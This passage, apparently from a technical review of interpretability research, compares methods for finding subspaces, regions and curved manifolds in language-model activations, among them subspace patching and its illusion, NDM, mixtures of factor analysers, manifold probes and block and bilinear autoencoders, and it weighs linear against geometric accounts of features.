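Bhalla and colleagues also argue that steering with one atom is brittle because it pushes activations off the manifold. In their steering experiment, they moved activations through the averages for successive values of a concept, and Llama's word probabilities changed smoothly. They didn't steer with single atoms for comparison, so the experiment doesn't test this explanation. Zaher and colleagues predict that the best steering direction changes from place to place on a curved manifold, but they ran no steering experiments.

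Some failures also have a simpler explanation: adding a new value doesn't remove the old one. Consider an activation that represents Monday, to which a researcher adds an atom for Thursday at its natural strength. If each day has its own orthogonal direction, Monday and Thursday then score equally. On the ideal circle, the sum points the same way as the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday, so Tuesday and Wednesday score highest. Steering fails in both cases, but only the circle predicts that the model will answer Tuesday or Wednesday instead of the original day or the added one.

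## Methods that search for subspaces, regions and manifolds directly

To cleanly change the day an activation represents from Monday to Thursday, a researcher has to remove the part for Monday before inserting the part for Thursday. This requires knowing which subspace represents the day, but a sparse autoencoder finds only single directions, which someone then has to group. Several newer methods look for structures larger than a single direction from the start. Some divide a whole layer's activation space into subspaces or local regions, some fit a curve to a labelled concept, and some learn dictionaries whose entries have several dimensions.

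### Subspace patching and its illusion

The usual causal test for such a unit is subspace patching. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, A and B, then runs it on B again with one part of the activation copied from A. For a single direction v of length one, the new activation is

x_B + (v · x_A − v · x_B)v

For a larger subspace, the same replacement applies along each axis. Suppose A is "The Eiffel Tower is in" and B is "The Colosseum is in". If the patch changes the answer for B from Rome to Paris, the subspace seems to hold the location.

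Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that this conclusion can be wrong. In a simple example, an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 for Paris and −1 for Rome, but no later layer uses it. The second is always 0, but a positive value would push the answer towards Paris. Paris is then (1, 0) and Rome is (−1, 0). Patching from Paris into Rome along the diagonal v = (1, 1)/√2 changes Rome's dot product with v from −0.71 to Paris's value of 0.71. This adds 1.41v, or (1, 1), so Rome becomes (0, 1). The answer moves towards Paris through a coordinate that the model never uses on these inputs. Makelov and colleagues call the first coordinate's direction disconnected and the second's dormant.

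In this example, patching the whole activation exposes the illusion, because it gives (1, 0) and leaves the answer as Rome. A subspace is therefore suspect if patching it has a much larger effect than patching the whole component that contains it. Such a subspace could also be one of two that both carry the feature and normally cancel out. Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely as a general explanation, since it would have to hold in nearly every feed-forward layer between two communicating parts of a model.

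Feed-forward layers are especially prone to the illusion. In GPT-2 Small, each has 3,072 internal numbers, and a matrix reduces them to 768 before they reach the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions are therefore disconnected. The risk also grows when researchers train a direction to change the output, as in distributed alignment search (DAS), because training rewards any direction that has this effect.

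Makelov and colleagues demonstrated this on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 completes with "Mary". DAS found a direction that seemed to encode the order of the names even in a feed-forward layer that contributes almost nothing to the task. In the residual stream, it found a direction that further experiments on the mechanism confirmed. They consider the residual stream safer. A direction there is disconnected only if every later layer ignores it. Hindupur and colleagues also trained a direction to change the output in their study of how Qwen compares numbers, but they supported the result by identifying neurons that carry its effect.

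### Dividing a layer into independent subspaces

*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) divides all the dimensions of a layer into orthogonal subspaces, using only the layer's activations. Huang and Hahn observe that many features exclude one another. For example, the previous token can't be both "the" and "under". They suggest that a model represents each group of mutually exclusive features in its own subspace, where the features can overlap with little harm because they never occur together.

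Suppose every activation is the sum of one of three arrows in a horizontal plane and one of two arrows along the vertical axis, and that the arrows vary in length. Projected onto the horizontal plane, the points lie on three lines, so each has close neighbours. If someone instead divides the space into a vertical plane and a horizontal line, the points scatter across the plane and their neighbours are farther away. The method, neighbour distance minimisation (NDM), therefore learns a rotation of the activations, cuts the rotated coordinates into blocks, and minimises

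(1/N) Σ ‖hₙ⁽ˢ⁾ − nearest neighbour of hₙ⁽ˢ⁾‖, summed over N activations and all subspaces s

where hₙ⁽ˢ⁾ is the part of activation n in subspace s.

Huang and Hahn also justify this objective with information theory. Distances between neighbours give an estimate of entropy, and a rotation leaves the entropy of the whole space unchanged, so reducing the entropy of the subspaces reduces the information they share. The argument is only approximate. The standard entropy estimate uses the logarithm of the distance, multiplied by the number of dimensions, while NDM uses the distance itself, which gives subspaces with large variance more influence on the result. Huang and Hahn tried the logarithm and found it didn't help.

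The objective can't determine how many subspaces there should be, so NDM starts with small ones and merges them. In GPT-2 Small, it starts with 24 subspaces of 32 dimensions each. During training, it repeatedly estimates the mutual information between each pair, divides it by the pair's combined dimension, and merges the pair if the result exceeds a threshold. The best version ended with 11 to 13 subspaces at the four layers tested.

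In a toy network that stored two groups of 20 mutually exclusive features in 12 dimensions, NDM recovered the two groups almost perfectly, with six dimensions each. With 160 or 400 features, the result was close but not exact.

Huang and Hahn tested NDM on GPT-2 Small with tasks whose mechanisms earlier researchers had worked out. In one, the model reads "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should continue with a number above 32. They patched each subspace in turn with activations from a prompt with the year 1701. Patching one 64-dimensional subspace reduced the probability of a valid year by 30 percentage points, and patching any of the other 12 reduced it by no more than six. Four more tests used sentences like the one about Mary and John.

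They summarised the results with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 if every subspace has the same effect and close to 1 if a single subspace has the entire effect. NDM averaged 0.71, clusters of autoencoder atoms 0.56, the better of two PCA baselines 0.38 and random subspaces 0.21.

NDM's advantage over atom clusters may be smaller than the difference between these scores. The 0.71 comes from the best of 24 settings, which Huang and Hahn chose using the same five tests. The worst setting scored 0.52. The atom clusters' score is also the best from 13 settings. When they trained NDM on OpenWebText, which resembles GPT-2's training data, the best score was only 0.61.

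They also applied NDM to Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma 2 2B, using prompts that contradict what the model knows, such as "Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature". When the model is asked to complete the sentence again, it can answer "Literature" from the prompt or "Physics" from memory. In Qwen, patching one 256-dimensional subspace stopped only the answer from memory, while a 64-dimensional subspace mattered only for the answer from the prompt. Nobody has worked out the mechanisms behind these answers, so this test is less conclusive than those on GPT-2.

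To address the patching illusion, Huang and Hahn choose subspaces without looking at the model's output, patch only the residual stream, and read the texts that produce similar activations in each subspace. The NDM objective also helps, because it minimises the total neighbour distance, which is smaller for the division that avoids the illusion. In the example with Paris and Rome, this distance is d when the plane is divided along its original axes and 1.41d when it is divided along the diagonals, which creates the illusion. However, training may stop before it reaches the best division.

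### Modelling activations as local regions

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, give up the idea that one set of subspaces fits the whole layer. They use a mixture of factor analysers (MFA), a statistical model from the 1990s that covers the activation cloud with many overlapping regions. An activation from region k has the form

x = μₖ + Wₖz + ε

where μₖ is the region's centre, the columns of Wₖ are its local directions, z holds the coordinates along them and ε is noise. Training adjusts the regions to make the observed activations as probable as possible. For each activation, the model then gives the probability that it came from each region.

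Shafran and colleagues fitted regions to 100 million activations from each of two layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. They used 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, each with ten local directions. Some regions cover a broad theme. The local directions of one region for films and television separate fantasy, sitcoms and spy stories. Other regions are narrow, such as one for the word "National" whose directions distinguish sports leagues from committees. Larger concepts, such as emotion, span several neighbouring regions.

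They tested MFA on a benchmark that measures how well a method can locate a variable in the activations and change the model's behaviour by replacing it. The variables were the continent, language and country associated with an entity, and the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Model and variable | PCA | Sparse autoencoder | MFA | DAS |
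|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 70 | 72 | 86 | 84 |
| Gemma, language | 56 | 59 | 64 | 70 |
| Gemma, country | 53 | 56 | 60 | 68 |
| Gemma, answer position | 78 | 65 | 80 | 92 |
| Llama, continent | 74 | 71 | 82 | 81 |
| Llama, language | 57 | 57 | 67 | 69 |
| Llama, country | 54 | 58 | 63 | 64 |
| Llama, answer position | 74 | 66 | 71 | 92 |

MFA beat the autoencoders on every variable, but the comparison isn't fully unsupervised. For both methods, a mask trained on the task selected which centres, directions or atoms to replace. MFA therefore finds useful centres and directions without labels, but it doesn't identify which of them represents the continent.

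The centres and the local directions hold different information. In Gemma, restricting the mask to centres hardly changed the scores for continent, language and country, but it lowered the score for answer position from 80% to 39%.

MFA has some protection against the patching illusion because it works on the residual stream and learns its directions from how activations vary, so a dormant direction should have little weight in those directions. But the mask is trained to change the output and could still pick a misleading combination. High accuracy on new prompts wouldn't rule this out, because a dormant pathway can work as reliably on new prompts as on old ones.

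For steering, Shafran and colleagues moved activations towards a region's centre:

(1 − α)x + αμₖ

A language model rated the resulting text for fluency and for how well it expressed the concept. In Gemma, the median combined score was about twice that of steering with autoencoder atoms. In Llama, it was about a third higher overall, though results were weaker at layer 8. A written prompt and ReFT-r1, a steering method trained on labelled examples, scored higher still.

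Part of this advantage could come from the test. Every text began with "I think that", which leaves the model almost no context to preserve. If α is close to 1, the new activation retains very little of the old one, which does little harm here but would be a serious drawback in the middle of a real conversation. The target concepts also differed between methods, since steering with each region or atom was meant to produce text that matched its own description.

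### Fitting a curve to labelled values

Modell's manifold probe, which found the curve of release dates and the sheet of American places in Llama 2 7B, needs a label for every input. It assumes that each activation is the sum of a point on the concept's manifold and everything else the model represents:

x = φ(z) + η

Here z is the label, such as a year, and η is independent of z. The centroids for each year would then trace the manifold, but the probe has to recover it from only a few works per date.

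It first looks for a function f of the label that a linear probe can predict well. It minimises

Σ (f(zᵢ) − w · xᵢ − b)² + λ₁‖w‖² + λ₂ ∫ f″(z)² dz

where the penalties discourage large weights and wiggly functions. The function must have mean zero and variance one, since otherwise f = 0 would be a perfect solution. The probe then finds a second function uncorrelated with the first, and so on. For each function fₖ, a regression in the opposite direction finds how activations change with it:

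uₖ = average of (x − mean of x) fₖ(z)

The estimated manifold is the sum of the terms fₖ(z)uₖ. On the ideal circle of days, the functions would be √2 cos θ and √2 sin θ, and the vectors would be ru/√2 and rv/√2. The sum would then be r(u cos θ + v sin θ), which is the original circle. A third function would fail because a linear probe can't recover one from a flat circle.

The probe has the same weakness as centroids. If recent works in the dataset were more often films, the direction for "film" would become part of the curve of dates. The fit is also looser than a smooth plot suggests. Modell rotated the first five functions so that each corresponded to particular decades, and linear probes predicted the rotated functions for new works with an R² of only 0.34 to 0.44.

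To test whether Llama uses the curve, Modell added αφ(z) to the activation at the last token of a work's title, for each target year z from 1950 to 2020, then asked Llama when the work came out. The test covered 1,400 works and 32 layers, and used a three-dimensional version of the curve. Intervening in the early or middle layers moved the answers towards the target year. The effect peaked at layer 8 or 14, depending on the work's decade, and disappeared by layer 20. Llama still answered with a year about as often as without the intervention, except when the target was in the 1950s.

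The intervention adds a vector to the activation instead of patching it, so the original date is still there. Modell also set α to 100, which by the probe's formulas is 100 times the natural distance between the curve's centre and a point on the curve. The result shows that these directions can influence the answer, but not that Llama uses them to identify dates when the values along them are their usual size.

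The probe is unlikely to find a dormant direction, because it learns from dates instead of outputs and its formula for uₖ gives no weight to a direction along which activations never vary. In the Paris and Rome example, the probe would return the disconnected coordinate, and steering along that coordinate would correctly have no effect. However, pushing activations 100 times farther than normal could still trigger responses that the model doesn't use on ordinary text.

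### Dictionaries made of blocks

A sparse autoencoder can also learn small subspaces in place of single atoms. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, group the atoms into blocks of b directions and rebuild an activation as

x ≈ Σ z_g D_g, summed over the active blocks g

where D_g contains the block's directions and z_g its coordinates. In two of their three designs, only the k blocks with the longest z_g stay active. The length of z_g indicates how strongly the concept is present, and its direction indicates where on the manifold the activation lies. The coordinates can be negative, so a two-dimensional block can cover a whole circle centred on the origin.

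Fel and colleagues compared several methods on synthetic sums of known manifolds, scoring how much of each manifold's variance a single unit could reconstruct. The three block designs scored 0.93 to 0.97 and a standard autoencoder scored 0.53. MFA scored 0.38 because it treats each activation as coming from one region, but these activations were sums. For example, if two regions each account for one coordinate of the point (1, 1) and MFA gives each a probability of one half, it averages (1, 0) and (0, 1) to get (0.5, 0.5) instead of adding them. MFA could learn a separate region for each combination, but seven days and 50 topics would require 350 regions. Adding the regions' contributions instead of averaging them raised MFA's score to 0.88.

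Activations also take fewer bits to describe with blocks. Specifying which 10 of 1,000 three-direction blocks are active takes about 78 bits, compared with about 239 bits for specifying which 30 of 3,000 atoms are active. On DINOv3, a vision model from Meta, the total description, including coordinates and errors, was shortest with blocks of two to four dimensions.

Even blocks that were allowed 16 dimensions effectively used about three on average. This estimate is the stable rank, the total variance divided by the variance along the strongest direction, and it can undercount weaker dimensions. In InceptionV1, an older image-recognition network, one block represented the orientation of curves with waves of one, two and three cycles, which accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. If each wave divides its variance evenly between two directions, the strongest direction accounts for 29.5%.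 The stable rank is then only 3.4, although the three waves occupy six dimensions.

All of these tests used vision models or synthetic data. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried a similar design on GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They add a penalty that lets each block shrink to the number of dimensions it needs. They also prove that single atoms can be very inefficient. If a feature fills part of a d-dimensional subspace and an autoencoder may use only k < d atoms for it at a time, the number of atoms needed for an error ε grows at least as fast as

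(1/ε)^((d−k)/k)

An autoencoder that uses one atom at a time needs twice as many atoms to halve its error in a plane, and four times as many in three dimensions. If it can use d atoms together, d atoms are enough for a d-dimensional subspace.

In layer 8 of Mistral 7B, one block contained the whole ring of months in calendar order. Eight blocks were chosen for their response to month names, and two of them provided 67% of the group's activity. In a standard autoencoder, 77 atoms were chosen the same way, and 12 of them provided 28%. On GPT-2, the blocks also reduced absorption, in which an atom for a special case fires in place of the atom for the general concept. Reconstruction was less accurate with blocks. Dalili and Mahdavi changed Mistral's calendar predictions by moving activations around rings of days and months, but those rings came from PCA, so the experiment doesn't test the learned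 blocks.

### Dictionaries made of quadratic forms

Bilinear autoencoders, the subject of *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025), replace each atom's dot product with a quadratic function of the activation. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, develop the method further. The strength of unit i is

zᵢ = xᵀWᵢx

where Wᵢ is a symmetric matrix. If W = uuᵀ + vvᵀ, the strength is (u · x)² + (v · x)², the squared length of the activation's projection onto the plane of u and v. On the ideal circle of days, this equals r² for every day, so one unit responds to the whole circle. To find out which day it is, the researcher projects the activation onto u and v, which come directly from the matrix.

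A bilinear autoencoder reconstructs xxᵀ, the matrix of products of every pair of coordinates of the activation x, instead of x itself. This matrix is the same for x and −x, so the autoencoder can't distinguish an activation from its negative.

Dooms and colleagues trained three versions on the 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model. An atomic unit measures a single direction, a composite unit combines a few, and an unrestricted quadratic unit can combine any number. Reconstruction of activations improved from atomic to composite to unrestricted, but this is weak evidence for manifolds because flexibility increases in the same order. Five dimensions captured most composite units well, while the unrestricted units typically spread over far more. The low dimension of the composite units therefore depends partly on their restriction, which allows only 0.1% of the mixing weights to be nonzero.

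Examples of the units examined include one for years, which appear as several separate directions. In another, uses of "drug" lie between coffee, smoking and alcohol. Versions of the autoencoder trained with different sparsity penalties shared only 15–50% of their units, but their overall subspaces agreed by more than 90% when the sparsity was similar.

Blocks and quadratic forms are unlikely to pick out dormant directions, because they are trained to reconstruct activations, and a direction along which activations don't vary leaves nothing to reconstruct. But Dooms and colleagues leave causal tests of their units to future work, so it is unknown whether Qwen uses those units.

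### What each method must be told

| Method | What researchers must supply | What it can't find | Language models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDM | Starting size of subspaces, merging threshold | Units smaller than the starting size (32 dimensions), subspaces that aren't orthogonal | GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Gemma 2 2B |
| MFA | Number of regions, directions per region | Separate parts of a sum, unless it learns their combinations | Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B |
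| Manifold probe | A concept, its range of values and ideally tens of thousands of labelled inputs | Concepts nobody has labelled | Llama 2 7B |
| Block dictionary | Maximum block size, number of active blocks | A concept in one piece if it needs more dimensions than a block has | GPT-2, Mistral 7B |
| Bilinear autoencoder | Number of units, limit on how many directions they combine | Differences between opposite activations | Qwen 3.5 0.8B |

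Only the manifold probe returns a curve or surface with a value attached to each point. The other methods return subspaces or regions, and researchers must then plot the activations inside them and work out what they represent. For the circle of days, NDM would at best return a subspace with 30 more dimensions than the circle needs, which could hold much besides the day. A block dictionary could isolate the circle without labels, but researchers would need to know the days to recognise it. Researchers could compare the four methods that work without labels by running them on the same layer of one language model and using day and month labels only to score the results. This test would exclude the manifold probe and Tiblias and colleagues' SMDS, because both need labels to find a shape.

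## Whether curved manifolds explain more than directions do

Researchers build block dictionaries and manifold probes in the hope that larger units explain more than single directions do. Directions can always describe a curve, because every curve lies in some flat subspace. For example, one can write each day on the ideal circle as a weighted sum of two directions without mentioning a circle. Researchers disagree about whether the circle gives a shorter description, whether it better predicts what happens when someone changes an activation, and whether the model computes with it.

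### What "linear" commits one to

According to Lee and colleagues, Smith introduced the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis (all features are directions) and the weak form (some are) in 2024. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong form "almost certainly false" for transformer language models, but accepts that directions approximate some features well over a useful range of strengths.

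Smith also gives three arguments against the strong form that don't depend on circles. Finding many features that are directions is little evidence that all of them are. A longer list of directions can also be a worse explanation. If a model represents coloured shapes with three directions for colours and three for shapes, an autoencoder with nine atoms could learn one for each combination, such as "red square", and hide that colour and shape vary separately. A system can also act on knowledge that it doesn't store as a variable. A chess program may prefer a move because it has searched a vast tree of positions, so no single part of the program holds the reason. This last argument applies equally to curves, since a complete catalogue of manifolds wouldn't contain the reason either.

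In Anthropic's updates, Olah calls features linear if they add and scale, even if they have several dimensions. Each ray from the origin through a manifold then has a fixed meaning. A probe or steering vector for Wednesday uses one of these rays, so the many successful experiments with probes and steering vectors don't show that features are one-dimensional. Olah describes such a manifold as something like an infinite, continuous collection of one-dimensional features, none of them privileged, but leaves open whether a small set of rays might be special.

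Accounts based on curves and on directions make different predictions about what happens when a concept changes value. In a version of the hypothesis that Lee and colleagues attribute to Park and others, a concept is linear if all pairs that differ only in that concept share a subspace, a linear probe can measure the concept, and adding a steering vector changes it. Suppose the days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle of radius one, with Monday at 0°, and the change is "the next day". The vector from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78). Adding it to Thursday, at 154°, gives a point at 136°, which is farther in angle from Friday, at 206°, than Thursday was. Each day needs its own vector, so an account that uses only directions has to list all seven. Because these vectors are rotations of one another, a single rotation of the circle can describe them all.

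### A theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that a special set of directions does exist. They assume that a model represents a text x as

f(x) = Σ zᵢ(x)aᵢ

where each aᵢ is a fixed direction of length one. The strengths zᵢ are never negative, and at most K of them are above zero for any text. Peng and colleagues call these hypothetical true features atomic, as distinct from the atoms that an autoencoder learns. They also require a positive number γ such that

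‖Σ vᵢaᵢ‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

for every list v with at most 2K nonzero entries. Without this condition, two different sets of K features could produce the same vector, and no later layer could tell them apart.

Their first theorem is a strong uniqueness result for the atomic features. It assumes that every combination of K features occurs with sufficiently varied strengths. No other dictionary that meets the same condition can then describe every vector exactly with fewer features per text, and a smaller dictionary would need at least twice as many for some texts. This answers the example of the coloured shapes, because nine combined atoms can replace the six only if redness and squareness always occur in the same proportion. If their strengths vary separately, "red square" is no longer a single direction. But the assumption is demanding, because mutually exclusive features, such as those for different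 previous tokens, never occur together.

The assumptions also imply that a circle of months centred on the origin, with nothing added to it, can't consist of atomic features, though a loop off to one side of the origin can. A centred circle contains the opposite, −p, of every point p on it. If p and −p were each a sum of at most K atomic features, adding the two sums would give zero from at most 2K directions, all with positive strengths, which the condition on γ forbids.

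A second theorem makes the theory testable by showing that even an autoencoder too small to learn every atomic feature will learn the most common ones. A feature is certain to appear in a dictionary of m atoms if its frequency is at least some constant times the total frequency of all features beyond the m most common. The guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the ith most common feature falls as 1/i², the number of guaranteed features grows as √m, so quadrupling the dictionary size only doubles that number.

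Peng and colleagues tested the theory on gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, two models that each turn a whole text into one vector. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 atoms and counted two atoms as the same if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7.

The theory predicts that many atoms in a small dictionary will reappear in all larger ones. Of the atoms in a 4,096-atom dictionary, 73% reappeared for the Gemini model and 69% for the Nemotron model. The theory also predicts that dictionaries trained on different texts will share atoms. Between 26% and 59% of atoms had a match, compared with a median of 1% for principal components.

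The third prediction is that large dictionaries will contain both general features and their special cases. In a dictionary with 512 atoms, one atom fired on 88–100% of the words starting with "ah", "ab", "ap" and "as". With 2,048 atoms, the corresponding atom still fired on every "ah" word but only 24–39% of the others, because narrower atoms fired in its place. With 131,072 atoms, a general atom for "a" again fired on 93–100% of the words in each of the four groups. The drop at 2,048 atoms disappeared when the researchers let the small dictionaries use as many atoms at once as the largest ones, so it may come from too strict a limit on active atoms.

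These results are good evidence that many directions are stable, and an account based only on manifolds doesn't obviously predict them. They are weaker evidence for the theorem, because the observed overlap is far larger than the theorem guarantees. Peng and colleagues explain atoms that have no match as "molecules", mixtures of atomic features that a small dictionary learns to save space. Missing matches therefore count little against the theory unless they persist in very large dictionaries. Peng and colleagues have yet to test the theory on the residual stream of a model that generates text.

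### Rings of dates without related directions

Peng and colleagues also tried to recover manifolds from atoms. They embedded all 366 dates of a leap year as strings such as "March 14", and found twelve atoms related to months in the largest Gemini dictionary. They then represented each date as a list of how strongly each of the twelve atoms fired, and PCA on these lists recovered the ring of dates. This calculation doesn't use the atoms' directions, so the ring comes from which atoms fire together and not from similarities in where they point.

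For example, suppose each date activates the atom for its own month at strength 1 and the atoms for the two neighbouring months at strength ½. The dot product of two dates' lists of atom strengths is 1.5 for the same month, 1 for neighbouring months, 0.25 for months two apart and 0 for the rest. It depends only on the gap between the months, so the principal components are again sines and cosines. The first two put the months on a circle and account for 50% of the variance, compared with 18% when the months are orthogonal. The next two account for 32%.

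The researchers recovered a curved surface for colours using eight atoms and 374 colours written as hex codes, the numbers that specify colours on web pages. The same atoms also fired on colour-related text in several languages and on paintings, which suggests that each atom has a meaning of its own. But both demonstrations involved selection. The researchers chose the atoms and the range of colours by inspection, and left out pale and dark colours.

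The demonstrations show that manifolds are compatible with atomic features, which is all that Peng and colleagues claim, but not that atomic features are more fundamental. An autoencoder calculates the strengths of its atomic features from the embedding, so if the embedding contained a smooth ring and the features covered overlapping pieces of it, their strengths would trace the same ring.

In the worked example, the two descriptions are interchangeable, because a rotation converts the twelve strengths into the coordinates of twelve waves and back. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses, which differ in which representations they treat as the same. If rotated versions count as the same, we can't choose between atoms and waves here from geometry alone. Atoms need only three nonzero numbers out of twelve for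 each date, while waves capture 82% of the variance between months with four numbers. Which axes matter for the model's computation depends on how later layers use the month representations.

Tracking the month atoms as the dictionary grows could distinguish the two accounts. If the months are twelve atomic features, the same twelve directions should persist. If they lie on a smooth ring, a larger dictionary should divide the ring more finely, perhaps with separate atoms for early and late January.

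The same comparison could test the method Engels and colleagues used to find circles, which relied on atoms with similar directions. Peng and colleagues suggest that this similarity is a side effect of small dictionaries. Among their atoms for words starting with "a", the median cosine similarity fell from 0.14 in a dictionary of 32,768 atoms to 0.01 in one of 131,072. But these words have no cyclic order, so the result may not hold for days or months.

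### The tangent test

Mackey and colleagues propose a way to split an activation into a linear part and a curved part without first finding any features. Their method uses the tangent space, which contains the directions in which a point can take very small steps without leaving the shape it lies on.

Take a ray first. An activation h = ac can move only along c, as its strength a changes. The part of h that lies along c is

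(c · h)c = ac

which is the whole activation. Now take the circle of days, where p = r cos θ u + r sin θ v. A small change in θ moves the point along t = −sin θ u + cos θ v, and

p · t = −r cos θ sin θ + r sin θ cos θ = 0

The vector p is perpendicular to its own tangent space, and c is perpendicular to the circle's plane. If an activation is 3c + p, projecting it onto its tangent space gives 3c and leaves p as the remainder, called the normal part. Separating the two parts requires knowing the tangent space at that point, but not c or the circle.

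The calculation depends on the choice of origin. If the circle's centre is at su, a point in the circle's plane, the tangent part becomes −s sin θ t. Part of the circle then looks linear, and the size of that part differs between days. Mackey and colleagues argue that zero is the natural origin, because the residual stream is a sum and zero has a special role in the rescaling before each layer.

Intensity causes a more serious problem. If the days can also vary in strength, the activation can move towards and away from the origin as well as round the circle. The tangent space then contains the whole of p, and the test classes the circle as linear. By Olah's definition this is the correct answer, since every point lies on a ray. But it means that the test can't distinguish a bundle of separate rays from a continuous ring of them. It detects only curves whose strength is fixed, while the loops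 that Engels and colleagues found in GPT-2 and Mistral varied in intensity. (Mackey and colleagues use "weak linear representation hypothesis" for a sum of rays and manifolds, which is not Smith's sense.)

### A network where the two parts separate

Mackey and colleagues first tried the test on a small network with 16-dimensional activations. The network had to add two numbers modulo 53 (so that 50 + 5 gives 2) and reproduce a list of eight numbers, only two of which were nonzero. It represented the sum on two circles, which together occupied four dimensions, while the list occupied eight.

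Keeping only the tangent part of each activation preserved the list almost perfectly but reduced addition to chance. Keeping only the normal part preserved addition but badly damaged the list. Of an autoencoder's 28 atoms, 22 tiled the circles and six were used for the list. The task each atom served could be correctly identified from the share of the atom that lay in the normal part.

This is an ideal case, because the circles were nearly perfect and the network had room to keep the two tasks at right angles. The result also depended on how the researchers estimated the tangent space. They got the best results by calculating how small changes in the input would move the activation. Applying PCA to neighbouring activations worked less well, because some neighbours belonged to other parts of the shape.

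### Three language models

The researchers then split activations from Qwen2.5 7B, OLMo 2 7B and Llama 3.2 3B. They again estimated the tangent space from small changes to the input, this time to the vectors of the last 16 tokens. To see what each part contained, they applied a linear map that estimates a layer's average effect on the final activation and then scores every token. For each prompt, they looked up the rank of a relevant word, such as an intermediate result in a sum or the correct spelling of a mistyped word. The table gives the median rank (lower is better).

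| Task | Model | Whole activation | Tangent part | Normal part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | Qwen | 65.5 | 30.5 | 3,923.5 |
| | OLMo | 14.5 | 9 | 165.5 |
| | Llama | 2 | 1 | 539.5 |
| Two-step facts | Qwen | 5 | 3 | 12,723 |
| | OLMo | 15 | 29 | 19 |
| | Llama | 16 | 23 | 104 |
| Arithmetic | Qwen | 35 | 6 | 12,942 |
| | OLMo | 7 | 26 | 3 |
| | Llama | 7 | 17 | 16 |

On typing errors, translation, rhymes and unstated associations, the tangent part did at least as well as the whole activation in all three models. But on arithmetic, the normal part alone did better than the whole activation in OLMo, and both parts did worse than the whole in Llama. These results fit the evidence that models add numbers on circles, but Qwen shows no sign of it, and the arithmetic test had only 25 prompts.

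The exception for arithmetic also depends on the readout. Mackey and colleagues repeated the test with the exact effect of each activation on the output instead of the average effect. The tangent part then gave median ranks of 1, 1 and 2 for arithmetic in Qwen, OLMo and Llama, while the normal part gave 566, 74 and 395. The exact effect varies with the prompt, so it may supply some of the answer, but the evidence that arithmetic relies on the curved part is still fragile.

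The broader finding, that the linear part carries most of the readable content, is better supported but still has limits. The readout is a linear map, so it may miss information that later layers extract nonlinearly. Judging by their relative sizes in the paper, the tangent spaces also had roughly 100 to 600 dimensions, far more than most estimates of a layer's intrinsic dimension. Those estimates are probably too low, but if the tangent spaces are too large, they capture part of every curve and make activations look more linear than they are.

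Other choices also affect the results. In OLMo, PCA on neighbouring activations gave a tangent space that contained about 98% of the activation, so projecting the activation onto it changed almost nothing. This space also overlapped little with the one estimated from small changes to the input, and the researchers suspect that the PCA estimate was poor in OLMo. In Llama, measuring distances so that rarely used directions count for more improved the normal part's average rank from 279 to 87. Moving the origin to the average activation gave slightly worse results than leaving it at zero.

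### What each side has to explain

Goodfire's researchers take geometry as the basic unit and call geometric structures the data structures of neural networks. They argue that studying a network's computation without these structures is like trying to learn how a laptop sorts numbers without knowing what bits are. Their example is the manifold of words that rhyme to varying degrees with "-ore". None of the labels on the 23 atoms that reconstruct this manifold mentions rhyme. The labels include "Words beginning with 'Hor'" and "Human evolutionary history".

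This is a strong objection to reading atoms one at a time but a weaker one to directions as such, because the 23 atoms together do rebuild the manifold, and the program that wrote the labels was not given the atoms as a group. Goodfire's researchers concede that directions "remain a useful tool" for taking activations apart, and note that some definitions of "linear", including Olah's, allow curved geometry.

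Those who favour directions still have to explain three results. Engels and colleagues found that moving a day around its circle changes the model's answer predictably. A fitted helix did better than the same number of principal components when GPT-J added numbers, and attention heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku rotate one curve against another. A list of atoms can reproduce each result afterwards, but you could not predict the rotation from the list. The advantage of curved over straight-line steering would be further evidence if it held up better when the wording of prompts varies. The proof by Yocum and colleagues also implies that geometry constrains even a model that uses only linear readouts.

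Those who favour the geometric account have to explain why clear shapes are so rare. A commenter on *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* reports that among about 2,000 clusters of atoms in Mistral 7B, only the days and the months looked clearly interesting, but allows that the search method, the models or the autoencoders may have been too limited to reveal more. Goodfire's later search of Llama 3.1 8B found more shapes, which supports that explanation but doesn't show how much of the model they cover. Supporters of the geometric account also have to explain why some atoms recur across dictionaries and training texts, and why Qwen compares two numbers along one direction although its numbers lie on a curve.

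Some results are hard to explain with either directions or curved manifolds. Lee and colleagues cite work on GPT-J and OLMo 7B that found linear representations for relations common in text, such as a country and its capital, but not for rarer ones, such as a company and its chief executive. The models might store the rarer relations along curves, or as scattered facts with no common shape. Looking for a curve in these relations would be a harder test of the geometric view than studying another calendar concept, because nobody can guess the shape in advance.

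Testing how a model represents uncertainty about the month would be more informative than plotting the months again. A researcher could write some texts that fit January and July equally well, and others that fit April and October equally well. On a flat circle, averaging the points for either pair gives the center, so the average can't distinguish the two cases. Twelve separate features could distinguish them, and so could a loop that bends out of its plane. The researcher could then delete the part of the activations outside the plane and check whether the model still predicts snow and heat for the first set of texts and mild weather for the second.
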